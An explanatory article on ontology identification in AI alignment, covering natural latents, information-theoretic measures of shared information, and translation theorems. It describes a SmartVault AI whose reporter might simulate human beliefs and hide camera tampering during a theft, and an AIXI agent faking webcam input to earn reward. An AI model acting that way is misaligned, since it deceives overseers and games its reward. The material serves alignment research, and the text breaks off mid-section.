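# Shared concepts as anchors for translating between human and AI ontologies

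## What does it mean to translate between a human's concepts and an AI's?

Ontology identification is the problem of finding what in an AI's model of the world corresponds to a given human concept. It matters for AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. People give instructions and ask questions using concepts like houses, thefts and illnesses, while a trained system stores what it has learned as many unlabeled numbers. One proposal starts from variables that a person can work out from what they observe and that a researcher can also read off the AI's internal state. These variables would serve as reference points for translating the rest.

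### Observables and latent variables

An agent's ontology is the set of concepts, or variables, that make up its model of the world. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. These are observables, variables the system can measure directly. Whether the sun was shining is a latent variable, because the system has to infer it from the measurements.

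What counts as latent depends on the observer. Astronomers inferred the planet Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and it stayed latent for all of them until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846. Even two agents with the same observables can infer different things from them. Friedl and colleagues imagine a drone that streams its camera and laser range-finder data to a human operator. The operator receives every laser measurement but can't interpret the cloud of points, so the drone's software may have a far better estimate of the size and shape of the objects around it.

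### Same predictions, different insides

Two agents can make the same predictions without having matching concepts. Suppose two neighboring gardens each have a crude thermometer that reads either "warm" or "cool". One forecaster's model has a latent variable for sunshine. Half of all days are sunny, and each thermometer reads warm with probability 0.9 on a sunny day and 0.1 on an overcast day. Given whether the day is sunny, the two readings are independent. Both thermometers then read warm on 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 41% of days, both read cool on another 41%, and they disagree on the remaining 18%.

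A second forecaster's model has no variable for sunshine. In this model, the first thermometer reads warm on half of all days, and the second matches it with probability 0.82. This gives exactly the same figures of 41, 41 and 18, so you couldn't tell the two models apart from any record of readings, however long. But the second model has no variable you could look up to find out whether yesterday was sunny.

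Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, trace this difficulty to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who raised it for scientific theories. Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, asked readers to take a physical theory and swap the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout. The new theory contradicts the old one as written but makes the same predictions, because no report of an observation uses either word. Quine thought this case harmless, and it is easy for a translator, who needs only a two-entry dictionary. The harder case is a rival theory that makes the same predictions but that no redefinition of terms can reconcile with the first. Quine left open whether our own best theory of the world must have such rivals. Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, has since proved that they exist for every consistent theory whose axioms a computer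 could list and which postulates infinitely many theoretical entities. The proof covers only theories written as sentences of formal logic, which neural networks are not. It therefore doesn't show that an AI's concepts can resist translation in this way, but it is a reason to take the possibility seriously.

Quine also held a separate doctrine, the indeterminacy of translation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* distinguishes the two. In his famous example, a linguist could translate a foreign sentence as "There's a rabbit" or as "There are undetached rabbit parts". If the linguist reinterprets every object and adjusts every predicate to match, each whole sentence stays true in exactly the same situations. Asking the speaker which one they meant does not help, because the linguist would have to translate the answer too.

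The rabbit kind of ambiguity probably shouldn't worry anyone who wants answers from an AI very much. A person who wants to know whether there is a rabbit in the garden gets the right answer under either scheme. Ambiguity would cause real damage only if two schemes fit all the evidence and still disagreed about what whole sentences convey. Quine suspected that this happens too, but came to call it a conjecture.

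### Where the problem came from

Alignment researchers first framed the problem in terms of goals. *Ontology identification problem*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, illustrates it with an imaginary agent that has unlimited computing power and is supposed to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond seems easy to define, as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms, but the programmers can still get stuck in two ways. They may be wrong about what the universe consists of, and so about what carbon is. Or they may know exactly what diamond is but not where to find it in the agent's model.

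The second problem shows up in AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that might be generating its sensory input and favors those that predict it well. If AIXI has a webcam, its designers know what each program's output means, because it has to match the bits from the webcam, but they don't know what anything inside the program means. A program might contain an atom-by-atom model of the room in a format nobody can read. The designers can therefore reward AIXI for receiving pictures of diamonds, but it will then arrange for its webcam to receive them whether or not there are any real diamonds.

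Fixing the format of the agent's world model in advance does not remove the problem. Arbital describes a version of the agent that can think only in terms of classical atoms. Faced with evidence of nuclear physics, it would conclude that it lives in a simulation on a giant computer made of classical atoms, and would try to make diamonds in the universe outside. Peter de Blanc uses the term "ontological crisis" for such a break between a goal and the model in which it is defined.

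In *The Pointers Problem*, the researcher John Wentworth widened the question from diamonds to more or less everything people value. Trees, rocks and cars are latent variables, which people infer from the light that reaches their eyes. People also care about the things themselves rather than their own estimates of them. For example, they want their friends to be happy, not just to look happy. An AI that serves such wishes has to work with variables in a human's model, and Wentworth asks which functions of which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to them. Sometimes none do, since someone may value the happiness of ghosts. But Wentworth notes that a tree is part of a pattern that repeats all over the Earth, and that a mind with a very different model could still notice that examining one tree gives information about others. This observation is an early form of the proposal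 to use shared variables as anchors.

### The SmartVault and its two reporters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, turned the problem into one about training. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. An AI runs the building's locks, sensors and motors. The AI is built around a predictor, which takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the video the camera would record next. A search procedure tests many action sequences on the predictor, and the AI carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people.

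Some action sequences produce a video that looks good because they tamper with the camera. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some way. So ARC adds a reporter, a component trained to use the predictor's internal state to answer human questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand, so the training set consists of simple episodes in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious on the video.

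To see what this training might produce, Christiano and colleagues assume that the person and the predictor each reason with a network of variables linked by probabilities. The person has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The predictor might instead have one variable for every point in space, recording what is at that point. A direct translator is a reporter that goes through those points, finds the diamond, and sets the person's variable accordingly. It gives what the AI's own model holds to be the case, in human terms. A human simulator ignores all of that. It takes only the footage, the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person would believe on seeing them, and gives that as the answer. (The second forecaster could answer questions about sunshine in the same way, by handing over the thermometer readings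 and letting the first forecaster's model do the rest.)

| Episode | Diamond | A person watching concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | In the room | In the room | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in plain view | Gone | Gone | No | No |
| Theft with clumsy tampering | Gone | Gone | No | No |
| Theft behind a perfect fake video | Gone | In the room | No | Yes |

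The training set contains episodes like the first three, where both reporters give the answer that matches the human label. A training loss that compares answers with labels is therefore identical for both, whatever formula it uses and however many episodes of this kind are added. The reporters differ only on the row that people cannot label. They are two translation schemes that fit all the available evidence but disagree about a whole sentence, which is the damaging case that Quine could only conjecture.

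Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter training would produce when both have equal loss, though the human simulator fits the labels better if they contain human mistakes. Friedl and colleagues reach a matching result for an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions. If the training method has no preference among agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. They prove this for the case where the AI and its developers use the same variables, so a shared vocabulary would not remove the danger by itself, and a mismatch between ontologies is an additional problem.

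The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses "ontology identification" in a somewhat narrower sense, for cases where the AI's model is probabilistic and corresponds to the human's in some way, and the main challenge is to find out how. In one of the easiest cases, a diamond can be located by looping over points in space. An AI might instead predict society from principles about the spread of ideas that don't refer to any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where the AI's variables are neither finer nor coarser than human ones and may not look like concepts at all. They could not say whether the problem made up 50% or 5% of what remained to be solved to get an AI to report what it knows. *ARC's first technical report*, a short announcement of the work, nevertheless describes the mapping between the two models as the core difficulty.

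### Shared variables as fixed points

The evidence in the SmartVault consists of answers, which are not enough on their own to identify the right reporter. The proposal examined here is to look for a further constraint in the variables themselves. It would find variables that can be recovered from both the human's side and the AI's side, called anchor variables, match them up, and use the matches to determine the rest of the translation.

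"Recoverable" needs a measure, because evidence seldom settles a question completely. Information theory provides one. The entropy of a variable X is its uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over the possible values x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average for someone who has learned Y. Say a friend flips a fair coin out of sight and calls out the result, but gets one call in ten wrong at random. The call leaves 0.47 of the original 1 bit. Mutual information is the difference,

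I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

which here is 0.53 bits, the amount that the call reveals about the coin.

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which recovery is nearly perfect. Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. Before seeing any flips, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about which side had the majority in the first batch. After seeing only the second batch, the observer has 0.058 bits left, mostly from coins so close to fair that the majority could have gone either way.

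However, a small amount of remaining uncertainty means little on its own. If the diamond disappears on one day in a thousand, the entropy of "the diamond is gone" is about 0.011 bits before anyone looks. A test that accepted every variable with less than 0.05 bits of remaining uncertainty would accept this one without any evidence. The remaining uncertainty has to be small relative to the starting entropy. Even then, it is an average, so it can hide total failure on rare cases such as undetected theft.

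The proposal can be read in two ways, which differ in where the variable is recovered from. In one reading, it is recovered from several parts of the world that both agents model. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a picture of a bicycle cut into small patches, where any one patch is enough to tell the bicycle's color. For a variable V and two parts of the world X₁ and X₂, the condition is that H(V|X₁) and H(V|X₂) are both close to zero. This condition doesn't refer to the person's mind or the AI's. Wentworth and Lorell use the term "natural latents" for variables that meet this condition and a second one, and they prove that translation is guaranteed for these variables. Sunshine in the two gardens doesn't qualify, since a single thermometer leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, and the second forecaster could do without the variable. With fifty such thermometers in each garden,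 the readings from either garden alone would show almost certainly whether the sun was out.

In the other reading, one of the sources is the AI itself. If O is what the person observes and S is the AI's internal state, the condition becomes that H(V|O) and H(V|S) are both close to zero. Researchers can check this on a particular trained network if they have access to its internals. The world-based reading requires no such access, and where its theorems apply, it gives a reason to expect the concept in an AI whose internals nobody has examined.

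The choice between the readings matters in the SmartVault. Let B be what a person would believe after watching the video. B passes the AI-based test perfectly, because it is completely determined by the person's observations and also by the predictor's state, which includes the predicted video. Whether the diamond is really in the room does worse, because the person can't tell from their observations if the fake is good enough. Taken literally, then, the test ranks the human simulator's variable above the direct translator's. The world-based reading avoids this problem only if someone picks the right parts of the world. The weight on the pedestal and the light bouncing around the room both carry information about the diamond, whereas two patches of the camera image share information about whatever the image shows, even if it is fake.

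## When is a concept encoded in two sets of observations, and why rely on such concepts?

The weight on the SmartVault's pedestal and the light bouncing around the room both depend on whether the diamond is there. It is hard to say exactly how much two such observables have in common, and information theorists have given several answers.

### Exact and approximate redundancy

A variable V is exactly redundant over two observables X₁ and X₂ if each of them alone determines it. In symbols, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

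V = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

with probability 1. Two copies of the same newspaper work like this, since either one gives you the headline. As Wentworth and Lorell point out, the observables then have to obey a strict rule, in this case that the two front pages never show different headlines. Real instruments seldom agree so perfectly, so there is also an approximate version. V is redundant to within ε bits if

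H(V|X₁) ≤ ε and H(V|X₂) ≤ ε

Whether a variable passes depends on how someone divides the world into observables. Wentworth and Lorell consider 1,000 rolls of a die that may be loaded. A single roll gives little information about the bias, but the first 500 rolls and the last 500 will give nearly the same estimate of it, so it makes sense to treat them as two large observables. *Natural Abstractions*, Erik, Leon and Lawrence's review of Wentworth's research, gives a more troubling example. Two particles move along a line and are always on the same side of zero, so the position of either one reveals which side they are on. A physicist could also describe the pair by their midpoint and the gap between them. The midpoint still reveals the side but the gap doesn't, so the redundancy is gone, although nothing in the world has changed. Comparing a person's observations with an AI's internal state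 avoids some of this trouble, because the two sources are given from the start.

Low conditional entropy also doesn't mean that anyone can do the calculation. Erik and colleagues mention one-way permutations, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to undo. The scrambled version of a message completely determines the message, so the conditional entropy is zero bits, but nobody can recover the message in practice. An AI's internal state could encode a concept in this sense and still be of no use to a translator.

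### Three measures of what two observables share

*Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (Yu and Tan, 2022) gives the example of two sets of pictures, one of airplanes against a blue sky and the other of unicorns against a blue sky. Intuitively, the two sets have the sky in common, and the amount they have in common is the number of bits needed to describe the sky. There are three standard ways to quantify this for any pair of observables X and Y.

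Gács–Körner common information is the entropy of the largest variable that is exactly redundant over the pair:

C_GK(X,Y) = max H(f(X)), over all f and g with f(X) = g(Y) with probability 1

You can find this variable by drawing a dot for every value of X and every value of Y, and a line between any two values that can occur together. If two values of X can both occur with the same value of Y, then f must have the same output for both, because each output must equal g's single output for that value of Y. So f is constant within each connected cluster of dots, and two observers can be certain to agree on which cluster their observations are in, but on nothing more detailed.

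Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the amount that one observable reveals about the other.

Wyner's common information starts from a hidden variable W that accounts for the whole connection between X and Y, so that they are independent once W is known. It is the smallest amount of information that such a variable can carry about the pair:

C_W(X,Y) = min I(W; X,Y), over all W that make X and Y independent

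Suppose two people in separate rooms have to produce fake records of X and Y that match the real statistics. Each can flip as many private coins as they like. Wyner's measure is the number of shared random bits they need for each pair of entries.

Yu and Tan prove that the three always come in the same order:

C_GK(X,Y) ≤ I(X;Y) ≤ C_W(X,Y)

If both observers can compute V, then X reveals at least V about Y, so the mutual information is at least H(V). If W accounts for the whole connection between X and Y, then anything X reveals about Y must also be in W. The three numbers are equal only if X and Y are independent once their exact common part is known. This condition appears again in the theorem on guaranteed translation.

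| Pair of observables | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair bit and a perfect copy | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A fair bit and a copy with 1% errors | 0 bits | 0.92 bits | 0.99 bits |
| The thermometers in the two gardens | 0 bits | 0.32 bits | 0.74 bits |

In the last row, the hidden variable that achieves Wyner's minimum is the first forecaster's variable for sunshine.

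### A copy with a few errors

The middle row shows why exact redundancy is too fragile to use. Let X be a fair bit and let Y be a copy of it that is wrong 1% of the time. The pairs (0,0) and (1,1) each come up 49.5% of the time, and (0,1) and (1,0) each come up 0.5% of the time. Since every combination is possible, all the dots are connected in a single cluster, and the Gács–Körner information is zero. It would also be zero if the copy were wrong once in a trillion times. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives*, a 2014 cryptography paper, states that Wyner's measure, unlike the Gács–Körner measure, changes continuously with the probabilities.

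Longer records don't help. If one person has 1,000 such bits and another has the copies, their full lists match with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Cleverer schemes don't help much either, by a theorem that Yu and Tan trace to Gács and Körner's paper "Common information is far less than mutual information". If the two people can't talk, and the chance that they disagree has to shrink toward zero as the lists grow, then the number of bits they can agree on becomes a vanishing fraction of the length of the lists.

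Approximate redundancy handles the same case easily. If V is the original bit, someone who has X has no uncertainty about V, and someone who has Y still has 0.08 bits of uncertainty, down from 1 bit. So V is redundant to within 0.08 bits, which fits the common-sense view that the two people have almost the same information.

The drawback is that the answer is no longer unique. The copy passes the test just as well as the original, and the definition doesn't determine which of the two is the real concept. Usually this won't matter, since they differ only 1% of the time. It could matter a great deal in the SmartVault, where "the diamond is in the room" and "the video shows a diamond" might differ only when somebody tampers with the camera.

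### What neither observer can see alone

A concept is usually a third variable that two sources each say something about. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed splitting what two sources reveal about a target T into four parts. Their method is known as partial information decomposition. The redundant part (Red) is available from either source, each source may have a unique part (Unq₁ and Unq₂), and the synergistic part (Syn) is available only to someone who has both. The parts have to add up as follows:

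I(T; X₁) = Red + Unq₁

I(T; X₂) = Red + Unq₂

I(T; X₁,X₂) = Red + Unq₁ + Unq₂ + Syn

The standard example of synergy is the exclusive-or function, which is 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. Many staircase lamps work this way, with one switch at the top and another at the bottom, and the lamp is on when the switches are in different positions. Suppose each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other. If a person sees only the top switch and a camera records only the bottom one, neither observation alone gives any information about whether the lamp is on, but together they give the full 1 bit. A search for variables that can be recovered from each observation alone will therefore never find the lamp's state. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down et al., 2026) gives the example of an encrypted letter and a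 second letter that explains how to decrypt it.

From the equations, adding the information the two sources provide separately and subtracting what they provide together gives Red − Syn, not Red. A system with 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy would therefore score zero, as if the sources had nothing in common. Williams and Beer criticize an older measure, interaction information, for this same problem.

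There are only three equations for four unknowns, so someone has to define the redundant part separately. Williams and Beer define it as the smaller of the amounts of information that the sources provide about each possible outcome of the target, averaged over outcomes. One of their examples has the same structure as a building where three situations are equally likely: all quiet, a fire, or a burglary. A smoke detector detects only the fire, and a motion sensor detects only the burglary. Each device provides 0.92 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the situation. By Williams and Beer's measure, 0.58 of the 1.58 bits are redundant, 0.33 are unique to each device, and 0.33 are synergistic. They explain the redundant part by saying that either source can cut three possibilities down to two. But a silent smoke detector rules out fire and a silent motion sensor rules out burglary, and it is not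 obvious that these should count as the same information.

Critics soon found a clearer case, in which the sources are two independent coin flips and the target is the pair of results. Liardi and colleagues report that Williams and Beer's measure gives 1 bit of redundancy here, although the flips share no information. The obvious fix is to require that, when the target is just a copy of the two sources, the redundancy equals their mutual information, which is zero in this case. However, *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that no measure can meet this requirement in general while also satisfying Williams and Beer's axioms and keeping all the parts non-negative. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches, and there is still no agreed measure of redundancy.

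This dispute matters little to the search for anchor variables. Suppose T is redundant to within ε bits over both sources. Then each source alone provides at least H(T) − ε bits about T, and the two together can't provide more than H(T). Subtracting the first equation from the third shows that Unq₂ + Syn is at most ε, and subtracting the second shows the same for Unq₁ + Syn. So if none of the parts is negative, the redundant part is at least H(T) − 2ε by any measure that satisfies the equations. The measures can differ seriously only for concepts that at least one side sees incompletely. Those include concepts that only the person or only the AI can make out, which are a separate practical problem.

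### Reasons to rely on redundant variables

One reason to rely on a concept encoded in two sets of observations is that each set can be used to check the other. Say a scale under the diamond and a light sensor in the room each give a wrong reading on 1% of days, independently. Both will be wrong on only one day in 10,000. This advantage depends on the failures being independent. If a thief has a trick that fools both instruments, the second adds no protection against it, and neither would more instruments with the same weakness.

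Another reason is that redundancy helps explain how different observers can come to know the same facts. Wojciech Zurek and other physicists have developed a version of this idea called quantum Darwinism, in which a property of an object becomes objective when many separate parts of its surroundings each carry a record of it. Light scattered off a chair carries information about its position in many directions, so several people can look at different portions of the light and agree about where the chair is. Quantum Darwinism is an account of how the ordinary world emerges from quantum physics. It suggests that the facts most widely available to observers are the ones recorded redundantly, though it doesn't show that any two minds will form the same concepts.

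In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth adds that redundant information is useful because what someone learns in one place applies in many others, as with the trees in *The Pointers Problem*. For example, any small patch of metal on a spinning gear reveals the gear's speed, which predicts how the other patches are moving. A system that must predict from whatever it happens to observe has good reason to track such variables.

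In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth makes a further argument from how children learn words. There are 2^1,000,000 possible images of a million bits each, and a rule for "apple" could accept or reject each one separately, so learning the right rule by elimination would take around 2^1,000,000 examples. Babies need only one or two, so they must start with a much shorter list of things a word might mean. This is strong evidence that people share some such list, but weaker evidence that redundancy determines which concepts are on it, since evolution could have given babies other preferences that an AI would lack.

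Even very redundant information may not be available everywhere. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, gives the example of a house with a directional antenna that broadcasts *The Simpsons*. People anywhere inside the beam can pick up the whole episode, but people outside it get nothing. A variable can be an anchor only if its signal reaches both observers.

### Throwing variables away to see what survives

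Wentworth's construction finds redundant information without a list of candidate concepts. It starts with a large set of variables, such as the genomes of many people. Each step discards one genome at random and draws a replacement from its probability distribution given all the remaining genomes. Where the others are identical, the replacement will match them, and where 10% of them have a mutation, the replacement will have it with roughly 10% probability. The redundant information is whatever can still be learned about the original set from the final one after many steps.

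As Erik and colleagues note, this is essentially Gibbs sampling, a standard method for drawing samples from complicated distributions. Statisticians normally want the starting point's influence to fade quickly, whereas Wentworth is interested in the information about the starting point that fades slowly or never.

The simplest case is a coin and a written record of how it landed. If the record is always right, throwing away the coin does no damage, because each can be restored from the other. But if the record has a 10% chance of being wrong, every redraw adds another chance of error, and after 100 redraws almost no information about the original flip is left. With a 1% chance, the loss is slower, but only about 0.01 bits remain after 100 redraws. Yu and Tan use the same back-and-forth process to calculate Gács–Körner information, so for two variables, redrawing forever gives the Gács–Körner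 answer and is just as sensitive to small errors.

This leads to an objection about variables with a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). If two of them have a correlation of 0.9 and both start two standard deviations above average, each redraw brings the expected value 10% closer to the average. After ten redraws it is only 0.7 standard deviations above, and it keeps falling. The values themselves stay as spread out as before because every redraw adds fresh noise, but their connection to the starting values fades to nothing. The process therefore seems to lose the information it was meant to find. The same is true of any fixed number of Gaussians without a perfect relationship among them.

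Wentworth's answer is to use very many variables. For example, suppose we have 10,000 measurements of a stick's length, each with a typical error of 1 centimeter, and we repeatedly redraw the length given the measurements, then all the measurements given the length. Because the errors largely cancel out, each redraw moves the estimate by only about 0.1 millimeters. These movements form a random walk, which grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the estimate will be off by about 1 millimeter after 100 redraws and about 10 centimeters after a million. In general, information about the length is preserved if measurements far outnumber redraws, and lost if redraws far outnumber measurements. The result of taking both numbers to infinity therefore depends on which goes first. Wentworth leaves that problem to others, and suggests looking in practice for information that takes a long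 time to disappear.

*Abstractions as Redundant Information* also sketches proofs of two theorems. The first is that if each variable interacts directly only with its neighbors, this remains true after you account for everything that resampling preserves. The second builds on the first and is that distant variables are then independent. For example, once you know how fast the gear is turning, knowing how the atoms rattle on one side doesn't help you predict how they rattle on the other. But Wentworth later told Erik and colleagues that the proof sketch of the first theorem is incorrect and the theorem itself might be false. Wentworth had also called it "basically proven" that a short summary can hold all the information relevant far away. Erik and colleagues objected that the theorems don't address the summary's length, and Wentworth agreed in a reply to their review that the claim had been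 too strong. A short list of redundant variables would be convenient for a translator, but these results don't establish that the list is short.

Erik and colleagues also question the focus on infinite limits. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but information about it is lost in noise long before it reaches another galaxy. A person and an AI that both need to know the speed will usually be close enough to measure it, so the relevant quantity is how much uncertainty each has left at that distance.

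## When does shared encoding guarantee that a translation exists?

If you can work out a fact from either of two observations alone, you can also work it out from any set of variables that fully explains how the observations are connected. Wentworth and Lorell proved a precise version of this in 2025. Their result is the strongest theoretical support for using redundant variables as anchors, but it depends on assumptions that a person and an AI may not meet.

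### Two models of the same observations

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each learn a probabilistic model of the same surroundings. Alice can stand for a person and Bob for an AI. Both models cover two observables, X₁ and X₂. The agents agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂, and they assign the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂. They can disagree about everything else, and their latent variables may have nothing obvious in common.

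The remaining assumption is that each agent's latents account for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. This is mediation. A variable M mediates between the observables if they are independent of each other once its value is known:

P(x₁, x₂ | m) = P(x₁ | m) × P(x₂ | m)

The mediation error is I(X₁;X₂|M), the information that each observable still provides about the other once M is known. In the two gardens, the first forecaster's sunshine variable has zero mediation error, so it mediates exactly.

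In the second forecaster's model, which has no such variable, the first thermometer's reading, X₁, is the mediator. This fits the definition because someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. For the same reason, an observable always mediates between itself and anything else.

A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy over the same observables. Sunshine is very nearly a natural latent when each garden has fifty thermometers, but not when each has only one. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, a 2026 post, gives the example of two people watching a room through cameras in opposite corners. The intended natural latent is what's in the room, since each person can tell this from their own feed and it explains why the feeds agree.

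### Why a mediator determines any redundant variable

The central theorem is about a redundant variable V and a mediator M, which can come from different agents' models. Suppose either observable leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about V, and the mediation error of M is at most ε_med bits. Then

H(V|M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

M carries all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. V can be determined from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, so it is part of that shared information and can be determined from M.

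Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem by manipulating diagrams of probability networks, but for two observables you can also get it from ordinary facts about entropy. Take someone who knows M, and split their uncertainty about V into the part that X₁ would remove and the part that would remain:

H(V|M) = I(V;X₁|M) + H(V|M,X₁)

The last term is at most ε_red, because X₁ leaves no more than that on its own and knowing M as well can't increase the average uncertainty. For the other term, note that X₁ provides at least as much information about V and X₂ together as it does about V alone:

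I(V;X₁|M) ≤ I(X₂;X₁|M) + I(V;X₁|M,X₂)

The first term on the right is the mediation error, which is at most ε_med. The second is no larger than the uncertainty about V that remains given X₂, which is at most ε_red. Adding everything up gives the bound. If all the errors are zero, V is exactly a function of M.

Low conditional entropy also means that some rule for computing V from M is right with high probability, which *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves as an open question. By a standard result in information theory, the best guess is wrong with a probability of at most half the conditional entropy in bits. For example, if the conditional entropy is 0.12 bits, the best guess is wrong at most 6% of the time.

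Alice's V and Bob's M belong to different models, and neither model specifies how V and M vary together. This isn't a problem if V is exactly redundant, because V is then a function of X₁ and Bob's model already relates X₁ to M. If V contains some noise, Wentworth treats the noise as unrelated to M once X₁ and X₂ are known, but isn't sure that this is the best approach.

### The coin example

Carol's coin shows how tight the bound is. Let X₁ and X₂ be the two batches of 1,000 flips, and let V be the side that came up more often in the first batch. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly and ε_med is zero. The first batch determines V, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, so ε_red is 0.058. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about V.

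This bound is somewhat pessimistic because it counts the 0.058 bits twice, even though one of the two redundancy errors is zero. Counting the two errors separately gives a bound of 0.058 bits. The true figure is about 0.04 bits, and naming the side favored by the bias would get the majority wrong only 1.3% of the time.

The translation doesn't run backward, though. Knowing that heads had the majority tells you very little about whether the bias is 0.6 or 0.9.

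### Translation in both directions

Suppose Alice's latent is a natural latent. Because it is redundant, any mediator Bob uses determines it. Because it also mediates, it determines every redundant variable, including any of Bob's. So it is both the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. If Bob's latent is natural too, each determines the other, and they are effectively the same variable under different names. When the conditions hold only approximately, the same bound limits the error in each direction.

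Now suppose Alice's latent mediates but isn't redundant, like sunshine with one thermometer per garden. Bob can use X₁ as his latent, as the second forecaster does. If Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's whatever Bob chooses, it must be a function of X₁. Bob could also choose X₂, so it must be a function of X₂ too. Being a function of both is the redundancy condition. A latent that mediates is therefore guaranteed to translate only if it is a natural latent.

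But a redundant variable can be guaranteed a translation even if it doesn't mediate. The majority in Carol's first batch leaves about 3 bits of the connection between the two batches unexplained, so it is far from a natural latent, yet any mediator determines it. For a question like "Is the diamond in the room?", translation therefore requires redundancy on the human side and mediation on the AI side. If the human's latent also mediates, it captures everything both observables reveal, including whatever the AI has found in both.

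Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. If two chunks of the gas are each much larger than a molecule and some distance apart, either one is enough to estimate the temperature precisely, so the temperature is redundant. Collisions scramble the molecules so thoroughly that, given the temperature, the details of one chunk are nearly independent of the details of the other, so the temperature also mediates between them. If Bob has no concept of temperature and instead tracks the history of every molecule between the two chunks, that history also mediates, so it must determine the temperature.

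X₁ and X₂ can also be the states of one system at two different times. Wentworth and Lorell consider systems in which part of the state stays fixed while the rest gets scrambled. For example, a deck of cards might be missing one card. You could identify the missing card by looking through the deck either before or after a thorough shuffle, and once you know which card it is, the old order doesn't help you predict the new one. The identity of the missing card is therefore a natural latent between the two times.

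Few natural latents are as exact as this one. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* matches mediation to Wyner's common information and redundancy to the Gács–Körner measure. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* notes that an exact natural latent exists only if these two measures are equal, and that a little noise is enough to make them differ. In practice, then, the strength of the guarantee depends on how small the error terms are.

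### If the two agents only nearly agree

A person and an AI will never assign exactly the same probabilities to everything they observe, and even a small disagreement about X₁ and X₂ can cause a large error in translation. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives an example in which somebody sends a million random bits through a communication channel. Alice is almost sure that the channel works and the output will be a copy of the input, while Bob is almost sure that it's broken and the output will be unrelated. Each thinks there is a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance, or about one in a quadrillion, that the other is right.

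Alice's and Bob's distributions are only about 50 bits apart by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Each agent's natural latent also satisfies the conditions in that agent's own model to within about a billionth of a bit. Yet Alice's latent is the entire million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because Bob expects no connection to explain.

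It isn't obvious how much this counterexample matters in practice. Fifty bits is the evidence you would get from seeing fifty heads in a row if you suspected that a coin had two heads. A single transmission would provide far more, so Alice and Bob couldn't keep disagreeing once they had both watched the channel in use. Some readers also argued that sudden changes in concepts are sometimes correct. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment, for example, could make neuroscientists adopt a completely different model of the brain. The counterexample is more troubling for situations that neither agent has seen. A person may think of the SmartVault's camera as a channel that works, while an AI that has found a way to tamper with it expects the video not to match what is in the room.

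The theorem's proof uses only Bob's probabilities, so disagreements between the agents matter when they keep V from being redundant in Bob's model. If the agents agree about X₁ and X₂, someone who has seen only Alice's model can infer that V is redundant in Bob's. That inference fails in the channel example, where the message is redundant for Alice but not for Bob. This suggests that researchers could rely less on agreement by checking on real data that each observable reveals V, and separately checking that the AI's predictions fit the data. The person then wouldn't need to forecast as well as the AI does. However, these checks cover only situations that appear in the data.

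*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* also offers a partial fix, in which each agent builds a latent by redrawing every observable from its distribution given the others. In the channel example, the resulting latents still differ by about a million bits, but Alice and Bob now agree, to within about 100 bits, on what any particular value of the latent implies about the message. The result generalizes, but its error bound grows with the number of observables, so it is most useful when there are few. Another option is to define natural latents by the true probabilities in the world instead of either agent's, though no agent can observe those directly. Wentworth has said that a version of the theory based on the lengths of computer programs still works when agents agree only approximately. A reader questioned whether this solves the problem, since in that version both agents start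 from the same data.

### If they divide the world differently

Describing a single observable in a new way, such as giving a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, makes no difference to the theorem because the information is the same. Mixing observables together does make a difference, as in Erik and colleagues' example of two particles on a line.

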